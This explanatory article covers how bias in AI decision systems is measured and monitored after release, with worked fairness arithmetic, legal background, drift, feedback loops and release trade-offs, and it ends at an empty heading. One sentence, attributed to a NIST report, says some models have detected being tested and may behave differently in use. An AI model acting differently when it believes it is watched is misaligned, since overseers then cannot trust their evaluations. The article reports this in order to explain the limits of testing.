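# Monitoring and correcting bias in AI systems after release

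## What bias in an AI system is and how it is measured

Organisations use AI systems to make or support decisions about people, such as which loan applications to accept, which job applicants to interview, which patients to call back and which benefit claims to check for fraud. Bias in such a system is an unwanted or unjustified systematic difference in how it treats or serves groups of people. Tests before release find some of this bias, and only monitoring finds the rest. Monitoring means measuring the system repeatedly while it is in use, with a rule for acting on the result. Anyone monitoring a system must first decide what to measure, and the common measures of bias often conflict.

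### Statistical bias and social bias

Statisticians call an error biased when it tends to fall in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while a scale whose readings vary evenly around the true weight is only imprecise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between systematic distortion and random error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 1270. Bias of this kind need not involve social groups.

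In the social and legal sense, bias concerns who is harmed. US courts generally recognise two forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group.

A system can be unbiased in the first sense but heavily biased in the second. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of health systems that use past medical costs to predict who will need care. Patients with poor access to care, African Americans among them, have lower costs than their health would suggest. A model could predict those costs without any systematic error and still badly underestimate how much care these patients need. Whether it is biased depends on whether one compares its predictions with costs or with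 need. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) make the general point in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference. Deciding what is "unwanted or unjustified", in the definition above, therefore requires a judgement that cannot be made from statistics alone.

### Where bias comes from

NIST distinguishes three sources of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices that favour some groups over others, often without conscious prejudice, and it reaches an AI system through the records those institutions keep. Statistical and computational bias comes from samples that do not represent the population, or from models that cannot extrapolate beyond their training data. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people take when they design a system or read its output, such as when a caseworker stops questioning the computer's score. Maghool and Ceravolo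 use nearly the same three categories, which they call societal prejudices, technical limitations and human subjectivity.

Bias in one system can come from several sources at once. Suppose a hiring tool marks applicants down for living far from the workplace, because long commutes correlate with early resignations. The correlation may be real, but where people live reflects housing costs and history, so the tool may shut out whole neighbourhoods, and a recruiter who trusts the ranking will pass the effect on. Schwartz and colleagues argue that most remedies deal with the data and the algorithm and overlook the institutions and people around them. This matters for monitoring because an audit of the model alone would not show how the recruiter uses the ranking.

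### Measuring a group gap

A group gap is the difference between two groups in one measured rate. Calculating most of these rates requires two facts about each person. The first is what the system decided, and the second is the outcome label, a later fact that shows whether the decision was right. For a loan, the label might be whether the applicant repaid it. Together, the two facts sort everyone into four boxes. The table shows these four boxes for an invented system that has judged 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

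| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, refused (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, approved (false positives, FP) | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified, refused (true negatives, TN) | 450 | 630 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
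| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 88.9% | 77.4% | 11.5 points |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that groups have equal approval rates. Equalised odds means that they have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) counts both among the field's founding definitions. The invented system satisfies equalised odds exactly but falls far short of demographic parity. Its precision, the share of approved people who are qualified, also differs between groups.

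A positive decision can be bad for the person it concerns. In fraud screening, a positive decision flags a claim, so a higher false positive rate for one group means that investigators investigate a larger share of its honest claimants. In medical screening, the usual concern is missed cases, and the share of cases missed is one minus the true positive rate.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these the relevant measure is calibration by group. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be qualified, and calibration by group requires this to hold within each group separately:

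share qualified among people in group g with score s = s, for every g and every s

All these measures presuppose a decision or a score. A chatbot's answers offer neither, so bias in generated text needs measures of its own.

The gap between groups can also be a misleading measure of bias. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and the approval rates look equal. If only ten applicants belong to a subgroup (a group formed by combining characteristics), such as women over 60, a single decision changes its approval rate by ten percentage points, and a fixed limit on the gap will produce false alarms. Group comparisons are least suited to disability, because the test under US law is whether an assessment screened out a particular person because of a disability. Schwartz and colleagues warn that closing the gap between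 groups does not prevent this.

### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known rule of thumb compares approval rates by division instead of subtraction:

ratio = approval rate of the group / approval rate of the group with the highest rate

For the invented system, the ratio is 31/45, or 0.69. The benchmark of 0.80 comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact.

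A difference smaller than the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, while a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere. The guidelines also tell employers to keep records of their procedures' impact by sex, race and ethnic group. Together, these provisions come close to monitoring, decades before the term was applied to AI. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse-impact requirements may apply to AI selection tools.

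A low ratio does not by itself establish unlawful bias. Under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, the complaining party must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may respond that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

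How much justification the law demands from employers is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that held the guidelines unconstitutional. It reasoned that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to decide by race. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the EEOC has put rescinding the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw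 Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent hiring discrimination had gone to the White House for review.

*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) reminded employers that liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The ratio is still a useful statistic, but it was only ever a reason to look closer, and US employers can now rely on it even less as a test of what is lawful.

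### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Nothing in the invented system treats a qualified member of group B worse than a qualified member of group A. The approval rates differ because the base rates do: 50% of group A is qualified, against 30% of group B. Write p for a group's base rate, T for its true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. Then

approval rate = p × T + (1 − p) × F

If a system approves 80% of qualified people (T = 0.8) and 10% of unqualified people (F = 0.1) in both groups, the gap between the groups' approval rates equals T − F times the difference in their base rates, the shares of people who are qualified. With a difference of 0.2, the gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if T equals F, which would make the system useless because it would approve unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

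Precision behaves in a similar way:

precision = p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

Group B has more unqualified applicants and fewer qualified ones, so with the same 10% error rate, a larger share of the people approved from Group B are unqualified. When two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their precision always differs, as long as the system approves some qualified and some unqualified applicants.

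In the example, equalising one measure makes others less equal. The system could raise group B's precision to 88.9% by approving 30 of the group's unqualified applicants instead of 70. Group B's false positive rate would then drop to 4.3%, so equalised odds would fail, and its approval rate would drop to 27%, lowering the four-fifths ratio from 0.69 to 0.60. To equalise approvals instead, the system would have to approve 450 people in group B, where only 300 are qualified. Even if those 450 included all 300 qualified applicants, the other 150 would be unqualified, giving a false positive rate of 21% and a precision of 67%.

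The same conflict arises when a system produces scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, the group's average score must equal its base rate, which is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The counterpart of equal error rates is that qualified people average the same score, x, in both groups, and unqualified people average the same score, y. Meeting both conditions requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 for group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the system never errs.

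Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and there is an argument for each. Equal error rates suit the view that equally qualified people deserve equal chances, but they depend on the quality of the outcome label. Schwartz and colleagues mention systems that use arrests and convictions as a stand-in for criminality. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that reproduces the arrest record perfectly will show no error gap. Approval rates need no outcome label, so they are quick to compute and unaffected by a biased record, but they don't show whether a difference is justified. Precision and calibration matter most to the person who acts on the output, such as a loan officer who needs a score of 0.7 to mean the same thing for every applicant.

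The choice of measure also depends on what data is available. Precision requires outcome data only for people the system approved, but error rates also require it for people the system refused. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Schwartz and colleagues write that there are many measures of fairness, that they depend on context, and that they cannot be reduced to one mathematical definition, and the arithmetic supports this. It is sensible to choose the main measure, and record the reason, before seeing any results, because an organisation that waits can nearly always find a measure on which its system looks fair.

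### From design to retirement

NIST divides the life of an AI system into four stages. In pre-design, people frame the problem and pick the data. In design and development, they build and train the model, and check before release that bias stays within limits set in advance. Deployment is the period of release and use. The remaining stage, test and evaluation, runs throughout the other three. Once people begin to interact with the system, Schwartz and colleagues expect the team to monitor it continuously, retrain it where necessary and, if that is not enough, take it out of service. Findings from use go back to pre-design, because the original framing of the problem may be at fault. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), an international technical report adopted in Europe by CEN/CENELEC, also covers every phase, including use and continual learning.

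Often one organisation, the provider, develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own work. A software company that sells a credit model is a provider and the bank that runs it is a deployer, though a bank that builds its own model is both. If the bank retrains a purchased model on its own customers, NIST advises the bank and the software company to assess the result for bias together.

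A system's results can also change without retraining, because the world around it changes. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, or in its accuracy. Fairness drift is a change over time in a group gap, whether or not overall accuracy changes. Suppose that a year after release the share of qualified applicants in group B has fallen from 30% to 20%, perhaps because a new advertising campaign reached different people. The same model still approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. But group B's approval rate is now 24%, its precision is 67%, and the four-fifths ratio has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53. A bank that tracks error rates but not approval rates would miss the sharp fall in group B's approvals.

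## Why tests before release miss some bias

Some biased systems reach the public because nobody tested them for bias. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for fraud risk without checking whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its model for bias. Both admitted this to Lighthouse Reports, which published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that closely examining the categories in Rotterdam's model in light of the history of Dutch welfare could have identified its racial and gender biases before the city used it. Monitoring is a poor substitute for such tests because the evidence accumulates only as the system harms people.

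Amsterdam tested its own welfare model before using it. The city ran the model on recent applications and had experts re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data, and most of the bias against applicants with a migration background disappeared. From June to August 2023, it used the model on all incoming applications. During this period, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the project that November.

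Lighthouse Reports published no significance tests, so chance may explain part of the reversal, and nobody has established what caused the rest. The reweighting had also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city could have found that gap in its data before the pilot, but it could not have seen the reversal until it processed live applications.

### Groups too small to test

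A test can detect a group gap only if it includes enough people from each group. Suppose a screening model finds 80% of true cases in one group and 75% in another. The number of true cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true positive rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With rates of 0.75 and 0.80, n comes to about 1,090.

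These counts include only true cases, meaning people who have the outcome. If the outcome occurs in 5% of people and the smaller group makes up 2% of the population, only one record in a thousand is a true case from that group, so the test needs about 1.09 million records. The table shows the results for other gaps.

| True positive rate in the smaller group (80% in the other) | True cases needed per group | Records needed |
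|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 80,000 |
| 70% | 290 | 290,000 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 1.09 million |
| 78% | 6,500 | 6.5 million |

Comparing the small group with everyone else helps somewhat, because everyone else supplies plenty of true cases. Detecting the five-point gap then takes about 600 true cases from the small group, which still requires about 600,000 records. A test set of 20,000 records would contain about 20 of the group's true cases, and the margin of error on the group's true positive rate would be plus or minus 19 percentage points.

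A dataset can be large enough to build a model by standard calculations and still include few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a kidney-injury dataset of 20,413 patients, of whom 508 were Asian and 731 Hispanic. A random sample of 511, the minimum for building the model under a standard calculation, would include about 13 Asian and 18 Hispanic patients.

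When a subgroup is below a certain size, even the largest disparity cannot reach statistical significance. For example, if a system refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a four-person subgroup by chance one time in sixteen, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for each group size, and Ferrara calls the region beyond it a "no-power zone".

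A test that finds no disparity for a small group is ambiguous. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the same result can mean that there is no disparity, that the test examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small to reveal one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such a subgroup as unresolved and instead examining how the decision procedure works and which features it uses. That review is possible before release, but statistical evidence requires enough cases, which may take a national benefits agency a year to accumulate and a single hospital decades.

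### Outcomes that come late or never

Some outcome labels take years to arrive. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of a report to child protection services. Anyone testing that tool today can use only reports at least two years old. The test shows how the tool would have worked for families under the policies of that time, and it would miss any more recent bias.

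Other labels are never available because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A lender, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

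Selective labels can completely hide a large gap in true positive rates between groups. Suppose a lender approves 400 of the 500 creditworthy applicants in group A but only 150 of the 300 in group B, so the true positive rates are 80% and 50%. The lender has repayment data only for applicants it approved. The only people it knows to be creditworthy are therefore the 400 and 150 it approved, and it calculates a rate of 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates is always zero when measured this way.

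*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that one common approach treats the labelled cases as if they were the whole population, but the two can differ greatly. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations. The city's own labels marked more than half of those cases as deserving investigation, while its ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

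Release does not fix this problem. A lender that monitors only its approved loans still does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it finds another way to learn about them.

### A new place or a new population

A model can pass a fairness test on data from where it was built and fail on data from elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to read chest X-rays and tested them on patients from other hospitals. One model looked for X-rays with no sign of disease, so a false positive meant declaring a sick patient healthy. On data from its original source, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points. On data from another hospital, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

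A model's fairness on data from its original source did not reliably predict its fairness on outside data. The researchers compared many models on 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on outside data, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. Overall accuracy carried over much better.

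The population a system serves can also change while the system stays at the same site. In February 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center extended a model that identifies patients at risk of suicidal behaviour to a much broader group of patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report that the typical number of flagged patients per true case rose from 19 to 136, although it stayed at about 22 among the original patients. They did not break the figures down by demographic group, but a test on the original patients would clearly have shown little about how the model would perform on the new ones.

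Fairness thresholds, which set limits on acceptable gaps, also transfer poorly between populations. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that auditors should have to justify a threshold again when they apply it to a different population.

A hospital that buys a model can test for much of this bias by running the model on data from its own past patients before using it, as Haoran Zhang, one of the X-ray researchers, advises in MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. But the provider usually cannot run this test for every future customer, and a small hospital may have too few patients in some groups.

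### Change over time

A local test also goes out of date. In the earlier example of drift, error rates held steady while the approval gap grew. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proved that this pattern reflects a general rule. When an outcome becomes more or less common in one group, error rates stay the same as long as the model's input data follow the same pattern as before, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. Equal approval rates stay equal only in special cases. So whether a test result lasts depends partly on which measure the organisation chose.

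Drift after release can reduce bias. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied the property assessments that determine homeowners' tax bills in Cook County, Illinois. The county had long assessed cheap homes at a higher fraction of their market price than expensive ones. Liu measured this with a slope that is zero when the fraction is the same at every price and negative when it is higher for cheap homes. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017. Prices then rose faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones while assessed values stayed frozen, and the slope moved to −0.38 before the county had reassessed any homes.

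The county introduced a new machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. The model removed about half of the slope in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the south. Part of the distortion in the south had already disappeared, and prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. An evaluation in either area alone would have attributed effects of the housing market to the model.

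The most detailed evidence on fairness drift comes from surgery. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, analysed 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race and by sex.

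Each model had two versions, one that stayed unchanged and one that was updated when an automatic detector found that calibration had worsened across the whole population and a further test supported a change. The updates adjusted the model's scores to fit recent outcomes. The mortality model received two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

The table shows the main changes.

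| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
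| Readmission | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and larger in later years than without updates |

The calibration gap between women and men also narrowed in the unchanged mortality model. Calibration gaps between Black and White patients were mostly stable with or without updates, but increased in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

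The gap between groups sometimes narrowed because a model got worse for one of them. In the pneumonia model, calibration held steady for women and deteriorated for men. Updating the model then helped men more than women, which widened the gap again. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so a correction fitted to everyone mostly reflected the data from men. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, though it was not statistically significant.

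Higher accuracy for a group also does not mean that a model serves that group better. At the start, all three models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the true positive rate for women was 14 points lower for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. Most patients have no complication, so a model that flags few patients can score well on accuracy while missing many of those who do have one.

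The study was exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for their number, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They compared only Black and White patients by race because other groups were too small. The data also included few women. The original test set contained roughly 34,500 operations but probably fewer than 30 deaths among women, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap between men and women in true positive rates on mortality ran from 22.5 percentage points in men's favour to 21.5 in women's. The models ran on past records and did not guide care, so the study could not measure how doctors would have responded to them.

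### Staff who respond differently to different groups

When a system advises a person, the bias in its recommendations can differ from the bias in the final decisions. Suppose a tool recommends release before trial for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges overrule 10% of those recommendations for one group and 25% for the other. If they follow all the tool's other recommendations, they release 54% of the first group and 45% of the second, a gap of nine percentage points that was not in the tool's recommendations.

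Human discretion in responding to an AI tool's scores can widen or narrow racial gaps. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that when a pretrial tool in Kentucky rated defendants as low-risk, judges set the rating aside more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The paper also describes staff screening calls about child maltreatment who helped close racial gaps by adjusting how they responded to the scores.

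Grimon and Mills observed how staff responded to the foster-care tool's score in a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports to a US child protection agency. Teams of social workers could consult the score for a random selection of families. Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Testing the model alone could not have produced this result, though it needs caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

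Before release, an organisation can test how staff use an AI system by giving them invented or past cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) observe in *Man and Machine* that such experiments simplify what a real judge knows and faces. Their review found that judges often override risk scores, but that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions. A test can reveal a confusing screen or an obvious misuse, but it is much less likely to show how staff treat different groups after months of heavy caseloads.

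### Decisions that shape the next version's data

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a system's inputs can change because of outside events or the system's own past decisions. The second case, feedback, can create a gap between groups that behave identically.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each file 5,000 benefit claims a year, and exactly 10% of each group's claims are fraudulent. An agency can investigate 1,000 claims. For historical reasons, it starts with 600 from group A and 400 from group B, picked at random within each group. It finds 60 frauds in group A and 40 in group B, and trains its next model on those findings.

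If the new model divides investigations in proportion to the frauds found, the split stays at 600 to 400 forever. The original imbalance never corrects itself, because each year's data appears to confirm it. Many systems go further and concentrate on the cases with the highest scores. A simple way to represent this is to square the number of frauds found in each group, a and b:

group A's share of next year's investigations = a² / (a² + b²)

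In the second year that gives 3,600 / 5,200, or 69%. The table follows the rule for five years.

| Year | Investigations, group A | Investigations, group B | Honest claimants investigated, group A | Honest claimants investigated, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 998 | 2 | 20.0% | 0.0% |

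By the fifth year, the agency investigates one in five honest claimants in group A and almost nobody in group B. Precision would not reveal the problem, because in both groups about 10% of investigations find fraud throughout. The agency's count of detected frauds would seem to justify its focus on group A. A test before release would have found only the first year's gap of four points. To find the later growth, the testers would have had to simulate several rounds of retraining and guess the rule correctly.

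In an early example from 2018, Ensign and colleagues (cited by Valdrighi and colleagues) used a mathematical model to show how predictive policing software that learns from recorded crime can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's fraud model adapted over time without meaningful human oversight. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

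A system that works well can also create feedback. If a hospital gives extra support to patients whom a model flags as likely to be readmitted, some will stay healthy because of that support and look like false alarms in the records. In a 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues list this distortion among the open problems of maintaining clinical models. If the support works better for one group than another, the hospital will measure a gap in false alarms that its own care created. A model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk of the patients whom the support helped most.

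## Choosing how much to test before release and how much to leave to monitoring

Because tests before release cannot find every bias, an organisation has to decide when to stop testing and start using a system. Halving the gap between groups that a test must detect nearly quadruples the number of cases it needs, so a short test catches large gaps and each further month of testing adds less. Longer testing also delays the benefit to people whom a better system would help.

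### Testing and monitoring compared

| | Testing before release | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether a feature such as a name changes the output, and group gaps on past data | Group gaps in real decisions, including the effects of staff, drift and feedback |
| Which groups | Groups with enough past records | Smaller groups too, once enough cases accumulate |
| Time to a result | Weeks or months | Months or years, depending on the outcome |
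| Who pays | Mostly the provider | Mostly the deployer, for as long as the system runs |
| Who suffers meanwhile | People whom the old process treats badly | People whom the new system treats badly |
| How to game it | Pick favourable data or a favourable measure | Set the alarm threshold too high, or collect no group data |
| Power to stop | High, because nobody depends on the system yet | Lower, because staff, budgets and contracts do |

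Tests are better than monitoring at establishing causes. A tester can submit the same job application twice and change only the name, so any consistent difference in the score must come from the name. Maghool and Ceravolo define internal validity as how far a model's behaviour follows from its design and not from some confounding factor. Monitoring is better for assessing external validity, their term for how well a model's performance carries over to real populations and settings.

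Monitoring results can be hard to interpret. In their 2022 commentary, Davis and colleagues tracked a hospital readmission model by dividing the number of patients readmitted by the number the model had predicted. The ratio seemed to fall in the last year of the data. The hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have started to overestimate risk, and it was impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

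Tests have the opposite weakness, because their conditions are artificial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so a single test run may be unrepresentative. Some models have even detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. These problems mostly affect systems that generate text, whereas a conventional credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time.

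Rao and colleagues also found that monitoring is immature, with best practices, validated methods and common terms still emerging. An organisation that cuts its tests short because it plans to monitor relies on the less developed of the two methods.

A hospital may also be unable to correct a bias that monitoring reveals. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial clinical models may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain them. A hospital that finds a bias in such a model can switch it off or wait for the provider's next version. They also found no agreed guidance on when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Both problems are easier to solve before the hospital signs a contract.

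### A release decision in numbers

Suppose an agency has a new system for deciding benefit claims. Each month, it would approve 100 people whom the current process wrongly refuses. It might also have an undiscovered bias that would make it wrongly refuse 40 extra people a month, all from one group. Monitoring would take 11 months to reveal and correct the bias, which would affect 440 people in that time. Three more months of testing would find the bias before release, but during those months the current process would wrongly refuse 300 people whom the new system would have approved.

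If p is the chance that the bias exists, the expected number of people harmed is 440p with immediate release and 300 with more testing. Immediate release does less expected harm if

p < 300 / 440, or about 68%

More generally, the break-even chance is

(people helped per month × months of testing) / (people harmed per month × months to find and correct the bias)

The result is sensitive to every number in it.

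| Change to the example | Harm if the bias exists | Cost of waiting | Release now if the chance of bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 300 | 68% |
| Monitoring takes 6 months | 240 | 300 | Any chance |
| Monitoring takes 24 months | 960 | 300 | 31% |
| Monitoring never finds the bias, and the system runs for 5 years | 2,400 | 300 | 12.5% |
| The system helps only 20 people a month | 440 | 60 | 14% |

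The agency could also run a shorter test. Suppose one month of testing would have an 80% chance of finding the bias. The expected harm is then 100 people from the delay plus a fifth of 440p, or 100 + 88p. This is always less than the 300 from the long test, so the short test is better whatever the chance of bias. It is also better than immediate release if that chance is above 28%. The long test would make sense only if a missed bias did far more damage than in this example.

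A poor test weakens the case for delaying release, because the delay does the same harm while the test prevents less. If the three-month test had only a 60% chance of finding the bias, it would prevent at most 264 wrongful refusals, while the delay would lead to 300. Taken at face value, this reasoning lets an organisation use its own weak tests as a reason to skip testing. The organisation also usually estimates how many people the system will help, and it may never have measured how often its old process goes wrong. Someone with no stake in the release date should check these figures.

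The sum also treats all wrongful refusals as interchangeable, although the people harmed and the people helped are different. Suppose the group affected by the bias makes up 10% of claimants and receives 10% of the benefit. Immediate release would then spare 30 of its members a wrongful refusal, while the bias, if it exists, would harm 440 of them. For that group, immediate release does less expected harm only if the chance of bias is below 30/440, or about 7%. If the chance is between 7% and 68%, immediate release would lower the expected total of wrongful refusals while raising the expected number in that group. The agency can't tell from the total whether this is just, but it can calculate the threshold for each group to see when it would be making that trade.

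### Between testing and full release

An organisation can learn about a system in real conditions without giving it full control of decisions.

In silent running, the new system scores every live case, but nobody sees the scores and the old process still makes the decisions. This reveals faulty data feeds, changes in the population and gaps between groups in the decisions the system would have made. The informative cases are those where the two processes disagree. If they agree on 9,000 of 10,000 claims, reviewers can concentrate on the other 1,000 and check whether the new system is wrong more often for some groups. Silent running harms nobody directly, though it delays any benefit. It cannot show how staff would respond to the scores, and the outcome is usually still unknown for people the old process refused.

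A limited pilot uses the system for real decisions in a few offices or for a short period, as Amsterdam did. It exposes fewer people but also collects evidence more slowly. Suppose the 11 months in the benefits example consist of three months to collect enough cases and eight to wait for outcomes, investigate and correct the bias. A pilot covering a fifth of claimants would need 15 months to collect as many cases, so the whole process would take 23 months. The bias would harm eight people a month, for a total of 184 instead of 440. But over those 23 months, the other four-fifths of claimants would go without a system that could have spared 1,840 of them a wrongful refusal.

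Small pilots work best for finding faults that show up quickly. An agency can speed up a pilot by choosing offices where the group it is worried about is large, but this exposes more of that group to the risk.

In a staged release, each expansion of the system depends on the results of the last. If the organisation picks the first offices at random, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without the system. That comparison helps separate the system's effects from those of outside changes. In Cook County, such changes would have misled anyone who evaluated a single area. The organisation should write down before the first stage which result would halt the expansion, because pressure to continue grows as more offices rely on the system.

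The last arrangement is release with an expiry date. The system must stop on a set date unless its owner shows that it still meets its limits on bias. Ordinarily, critics have to prove that a system should stop. With an expiry date, an organisation that collected no group data would lose permission to use the system. The arrangement works only if the organisation has another process to fall back on and someone enforces the date.

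### When monitoring cannot replace testing

Monitoring limits harm only if somebody can see the bias, stop it and repair most of the damage. In some uses, one of these is impossible.

Some harm is irreversible. An agency that wrongly refuses a benefit can pay the money it owes later, although the claimant may have gone into debt by then. But correcting a screening model does not restore the chance of early treatment to a patient whose cancer it missed. In such a case, the 440 people in the example would count for much more than the 300 if the old process made less serious mistakes.

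Monitoring cannot detect some kinds of harm, such as a lender's bias against creditworthy applicants it refuses. In the release calculation, this bias belongs in the row where monitoring never finds it, so the break-even chance falls to 12.5%.

Monitoring only documents harm if nobody can withdraw the system. This can happen because the contract does not allow withdrawal, or because the organisation may have dismissed the staff who ran the old process.

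In all these cases, the organisation needs stronger evidence before release. If the affected group is too small for any test to provide that evidence, the organisation can restrict the system to decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, the system could approve claims automatically and pass every possible refusal to a person. This can still favour some groups if the system approves their claims faster, but a slow approval is easier to correct than a wrongful refusal. If the organisation can neither get the evidence nor restrict the system in this way, it should not release the system for that use.

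### Is monitored release an experiment on the public?

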